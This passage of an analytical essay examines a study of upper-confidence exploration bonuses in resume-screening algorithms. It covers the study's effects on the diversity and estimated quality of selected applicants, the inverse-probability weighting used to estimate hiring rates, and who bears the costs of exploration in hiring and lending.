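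But that is true of every group that breaks even. With these payoffs, two groups with the same repayment rate have the same variance, however widely credit scores differ within each group. The algorithm can prefer the lower-variance group only if the payoffs also differ in size, for example because some defaults cost more than others. A recommender would have to learn from ratings rather than clicks.

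A small group has a different problem, which is that it recovers slowly from a bad start. If the lender keeps a separate record for each group and explores at the same rate in all of them, a group with a tenth as many applicants gets a tenth as many exploratory loans per month and takes about ten times as long to recover. The best evidence on exploration bonuses for people comes from hiring and concerns this second problem.

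### The firm and the screening rules

In *Hiring as Exploration*, Li, Raymond and Bergman (2025) studied 88,666 applications for jobs in data science, business analysis and finance at a Fortune 500 company between January 2016 and April 2019. Recruiters rejected about 95% of applicants after reading their resumes, and the company hired about 10% of the people it interviewed.

The algorithms predict whether an applicant would receive and accept a job offer if interviewed. This outcome measures quality by the firm's own standards, so if its interviewers are biased against a group, the algorithms learn that bias.

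The study is retrospective. The algorithms learned from 2,617 interviews in 2016 and 2017, then screened the 39,947 later applications and selected as many people as the recruiters had, 2,275. The published version compares the recruiters with two rules:

- The *updated supervised model* predicts each applicant's chance of being hired with a logistic regression and selects the applicants with the highest predictions. It refits the regression after every 100 applicants. In bandit terms, this is greedy choice.
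- The *bonus rule* uses the same kind of regression and the same updates, but adds an upper-confidence bonus to each prediction.

An earlier draft, Li, Raymond and Bergman (2021), also tested a *fixed supervised model*, which never learns from new interviews.

The updates could use an applicant's outcome only if the firm had actually interviewed that person. If the bonus rule's choices were unrelated to the recruiters', only about 130 of its 2,275 selections would have been interviewed. This assumption is roughly true among interviewed applicants, where the bonus rule's ranking agrees with a model of the recruiters' preferences only slightly more often than chance. Both rules therefore had very little new data to learn from.

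### A bonus for unusual applicants

Let $x$ be the list of an applicant's features, such as education, work history, race and gender, and let $\bar x$ be the average list. The bonus rule's score is

$$\hat p(x)+1.96\,\sqrt{(x-\bar x)^\top V^{-1}(x-\bar x)},\qquad V=\sum_{j}(x_j-\bar x)(x_j-\bar x)^\top ,$$

where $\hat p(x)$ is the predicted chance of being hired and the sum covers everyone in the training data. The bonus is large for an applicant whose features are far from the average, especially if those features hardly vary in the training data.

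With a single yes-or-no feature, the formula reduces to a count, much as in UCB1. Suppose 125 of 2,500 people in the training data have a certain degree. The square root is 0.087 for applicants with the degree and 0.0046 for those without it, so the bonuses are 0.17 and 0.009. Doubling the data in the same proportions would divide both bonuses by $\sqrt2$.

The real rule uses many more features, 106 according to the appendix to a later version, Li, Raymond and Bergman (2024). With 2,500 people in the training data, a typical applicant's bonus would be about 0.40. If the features were uncorrelated, an applicant from a group that makes up 5% of the data would get only slightly more, about 0.44. This fits the finding that Black and Hispanic applicants received only slightly larger bonuses on average. But when a rule selects fewer than 6% of applicants, a small difference in scores can make a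 large difference in who gets an interview.

### Who was selected

| | Applicants | Recruiters | Updated supervised model | Bonus rule |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Black | 9% | 5% | 1.5% | 16% |
| Hispanic | 4% | 4.5% | 3% | 9% |
| Female | 34% | 34% | 41% | 38% |
| Hired if interviewed | – | 10% | 32% | 27% |

Estimated hiring rates suggest that both algorithms select much stronger candidates than the recruiters did. Black and Hispanic applicants together make up 9.4% of the recruiters' selections, 4.2% of the supervised model's and 24.3% of the bonus rule's. Both algorithms also select more women than the recruiters did, but the supervised model selects the most, so exploration doesn't explain that gain.

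In the 2021 draft, about 2% of the applicants selected by the fixed model were Black or Hispanic, compared with 5% for the updated model and 24% for the bonus rule. The estimated hiring rates were 24%, 35% and 33%, respectively. Updating therefore seemed to improve quality a great deal, which is surprising given how few new outcomes the model could use. Women made up 48% of the bonus rule's selections in the draft, ten percentage points more than in the published version, so that result is sensitive to the details of the analysis.

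Li and colleagues also removed race, ethnicity and gender from the features. The share of Black and Hispanic applicants among those the bonus rule selected fell from 24% to 14%, still above the recruiters' share, and estimated quality declined slightly. The share of Asian applicants rose from 43% to 63%. Being Asian is very common in the applicant pool, so including race had lowered Asian applicants' bonuses. Without it, their less common schools and work histories stood out. Who counts as unusual therefore depends on which features the designer includes.

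A designer could instead set each group's share of selections directly. *Group Fairness in Bandit Arm Selection* (2019) gives the example of a lender who wants to fund women and men equally often, or in proportion to their shares of the population. Li and colleagues tested a quota that made the supervised model's selections match the applicant pool within every 100 applicants. The estimated hiring rate fell from 32% to about 10%. They argue that a quota forces the firm to select minority applicants even when strong ones are scarce.

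The quota can't explain the whole drop, because it moved only about 17% of the interviews from one group to another. Even if the firm would have hired everyone who lost an interview and none of the people who replaced them, the hiring rate would have fallen only to about 15%. The rest of the drop must come from other changes in who was selected, or from noise in the estimates.

### Outcomes of interviews that never took place

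To estimate hiring rates for people the firm never interviewed, Li and colleagues used inverse-probability weights. Here the weights serve to evaluate the rules and play no part in their choices. Let $q(x)$ be the probability that a recruiter would interview an applicant with features $x$, and let $Y$ be 1 if the firm hired the applicant and 0 otherwise. The estimated hiring rate is

$$\frac{1}{2275}\sum_{\substack{\text{interviewed applicants}\\ \text{whom the rule also selects}}}\frac{Y_i}{q(x_i)} .$$

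Li and colleagues had to estimate these probabilities, so any errors in their model carry over into the weights. The model ranks a random interviewed applicant above a random rejected one 77% of the time.

The method also assumes that every applicant a rule selects had some chance of an interview. The estimated probabilities support this, since none are at or near zero. Finally, the method assumes that recruiters had no useful information beyond the features in the data. If they did, the people they interviewed would be better than others with the same features, and the weights would make the algorithms look too good.

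The second assumption is plausible because the recruiters never met the applicants and saw little more than standardized resume data. Li and colleagues also tested it. The firm assigned applicants to recruiters at random, and some recruiters were much stricter than others. If recruiters had useful hidden information, the applicants whom strict recruiters selected for interviews should have done better, but they did not.

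This test pools all groups, so it could miss a problem confined to one of them. Suppose recruiters interview only the most impressive Black applicants, judging by something that isn't in the data. The bonus rule would learn from an unusually strong sample and overestimate the other Black applicants.

Two other comparisons do not use the weights. Li and colleagues ranked the applicants the firm had interviewed, once by the bonus rule and once by a model of the recruiters' choices, and took the top half of each ranking. The firm had hired 16.6% of the applicants who were only in the bonus rule's top half, compared with 6.3% of those who were only in the recruiters' top half. This is strong evidence that the algorithm's scores contain information that the recruiters missed.

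The other comparison is among borderline applicants, whom a lenient recruiter would interview and a strict one would reject. The evidence here is weaker than the paper's summary suggests. Under the bonus rule, the estimated hiring rate is 8.5% for high scorers and 6.3% for low scorers, a difference smaller than its standard error if the two estimates are independent. The same is true of the increase in the share of Black and Hispanic applicants, from 6.9% to 9.8%. Only the supervised model's effect on diversity is clear, since Black and Hispanic applicants make up 4.5% of its high scorers and 13.9% of its low scorers.

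Li and colleagues acknowledge that an experiment with randomly assigned screening methods would be more convincing. In the industry surveys they reviewed, they found no reports of firms using bandit algorithms for hiring.

### Rare groups and variable groups

A bonus may favor a group because the algorithm has seen few of its members, or because the group's outcomes vary more. Haupt and Narayanan conflate these reasons when they recommend judging minority borrowers optimistically. They describe this as an adjustment for those borrowers' risk profile, but justify it by saying that the lender may have less information about them.

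The hiring study can identify only the effect of rarity. Its bonus depends on applicants' features, not on how much outcomes vary. Since the outcome is either hired or not hired, groups with equal hiring rates have equal variance anyway. To test the effect of variance, a study would need an outcome such as sales or output, and groups with similar averages but different spreads. A variance-aware bonus would then favor the more variable group even if both groups were equally common.

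It is also uncertain whether the bonus corrected any false pessimism. The share of Black and Hispanic applicants among those the bonus rule selected did not fall over the 16 months, and Li and colleagues take this as a sign that those applicants did well enough for the rule to keep selecting them. But the rule selected about 550 of them, and a rough calculation suggests that only about two dozen had real interviews it could learn from. With so little new information, the bonuses would have stayed high even if the applicants had done poorly.

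Li and colleagues found no evidence of learning by either algorithm in the real data, so they ran simulations in which every selected applicant has an outcome. When they made Black applicants' chances of being hired rise steadily over a year, the bonus rule learned of the change much sooner than the supervised model, which rarely selected Black applicants and so had few of their outcomes to learn from. The supervised model also learned quickly about Asian and White applicants, who were already common in the data.

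### Who pays for exploration

Part of the burden of exploration falls on the firm, whose employees spend time interviewing. At the estimated rates, 230 hires would take about 720 interviews with the supervised model, 850 with the bonus rule and 2,300 with the recruiters. Exploration would require about 130 extra interviews, far fewer than the firm could save by replacing its current screening with either algorithm.

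The bonus also disadvantages some applicants. The number of interviews is fixed, and about 460 of the 2,275 go to Black or Hispanic applicants under the bonus rule but would go to others under the supervised model. Someone with a higher predicted chance of being hired can lose an interview because the firm already knows enough about similar people. Such an applicant could reasonably object.

The supervised model also disadvantages applicants from groups the firm knows little about, since it favors groups with proven track records. The applicants who lose out under the bonus rule may not be stronger than those who gain. Li and colleagues compared the interviewed applicants whom each algorithm ranked in its top half. The firm had hired 10.7% of those whom only the bonus rule ranked there and 8.2% of those whom only the supervised model did.

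Li and colleagues also point out that the bonuses shrink as data accumulate, so a group keeps its gains only if its members do well. When they simulated a fall in the quality of Black or Hispanic applicants, the bonus rule soon selected far fewer of them. It still selected a few because they remained rare in the data, and those people would have gone through interviews with little chance of being hired.

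An unsuccessful interview takes some of an applicant's time, but an exploratory loan that ends in default can leave the borrower in debt with a damaged credit record. The case for exploring is therefore weaker in lending, even if the lender can afford the losses.

*Exploration for Human Capital*, a study of the MBA job market, found that uncertainty about how well candidates fit an industry reduces hiring, especially where firing and replacing people costs more. Firms in the study valued probationary work because it let them learn about a candidate before fully committing. An interview also lets a firm learn about a candidate and costs much less, so resume screening is one of the easier places to try an exploration bonus.
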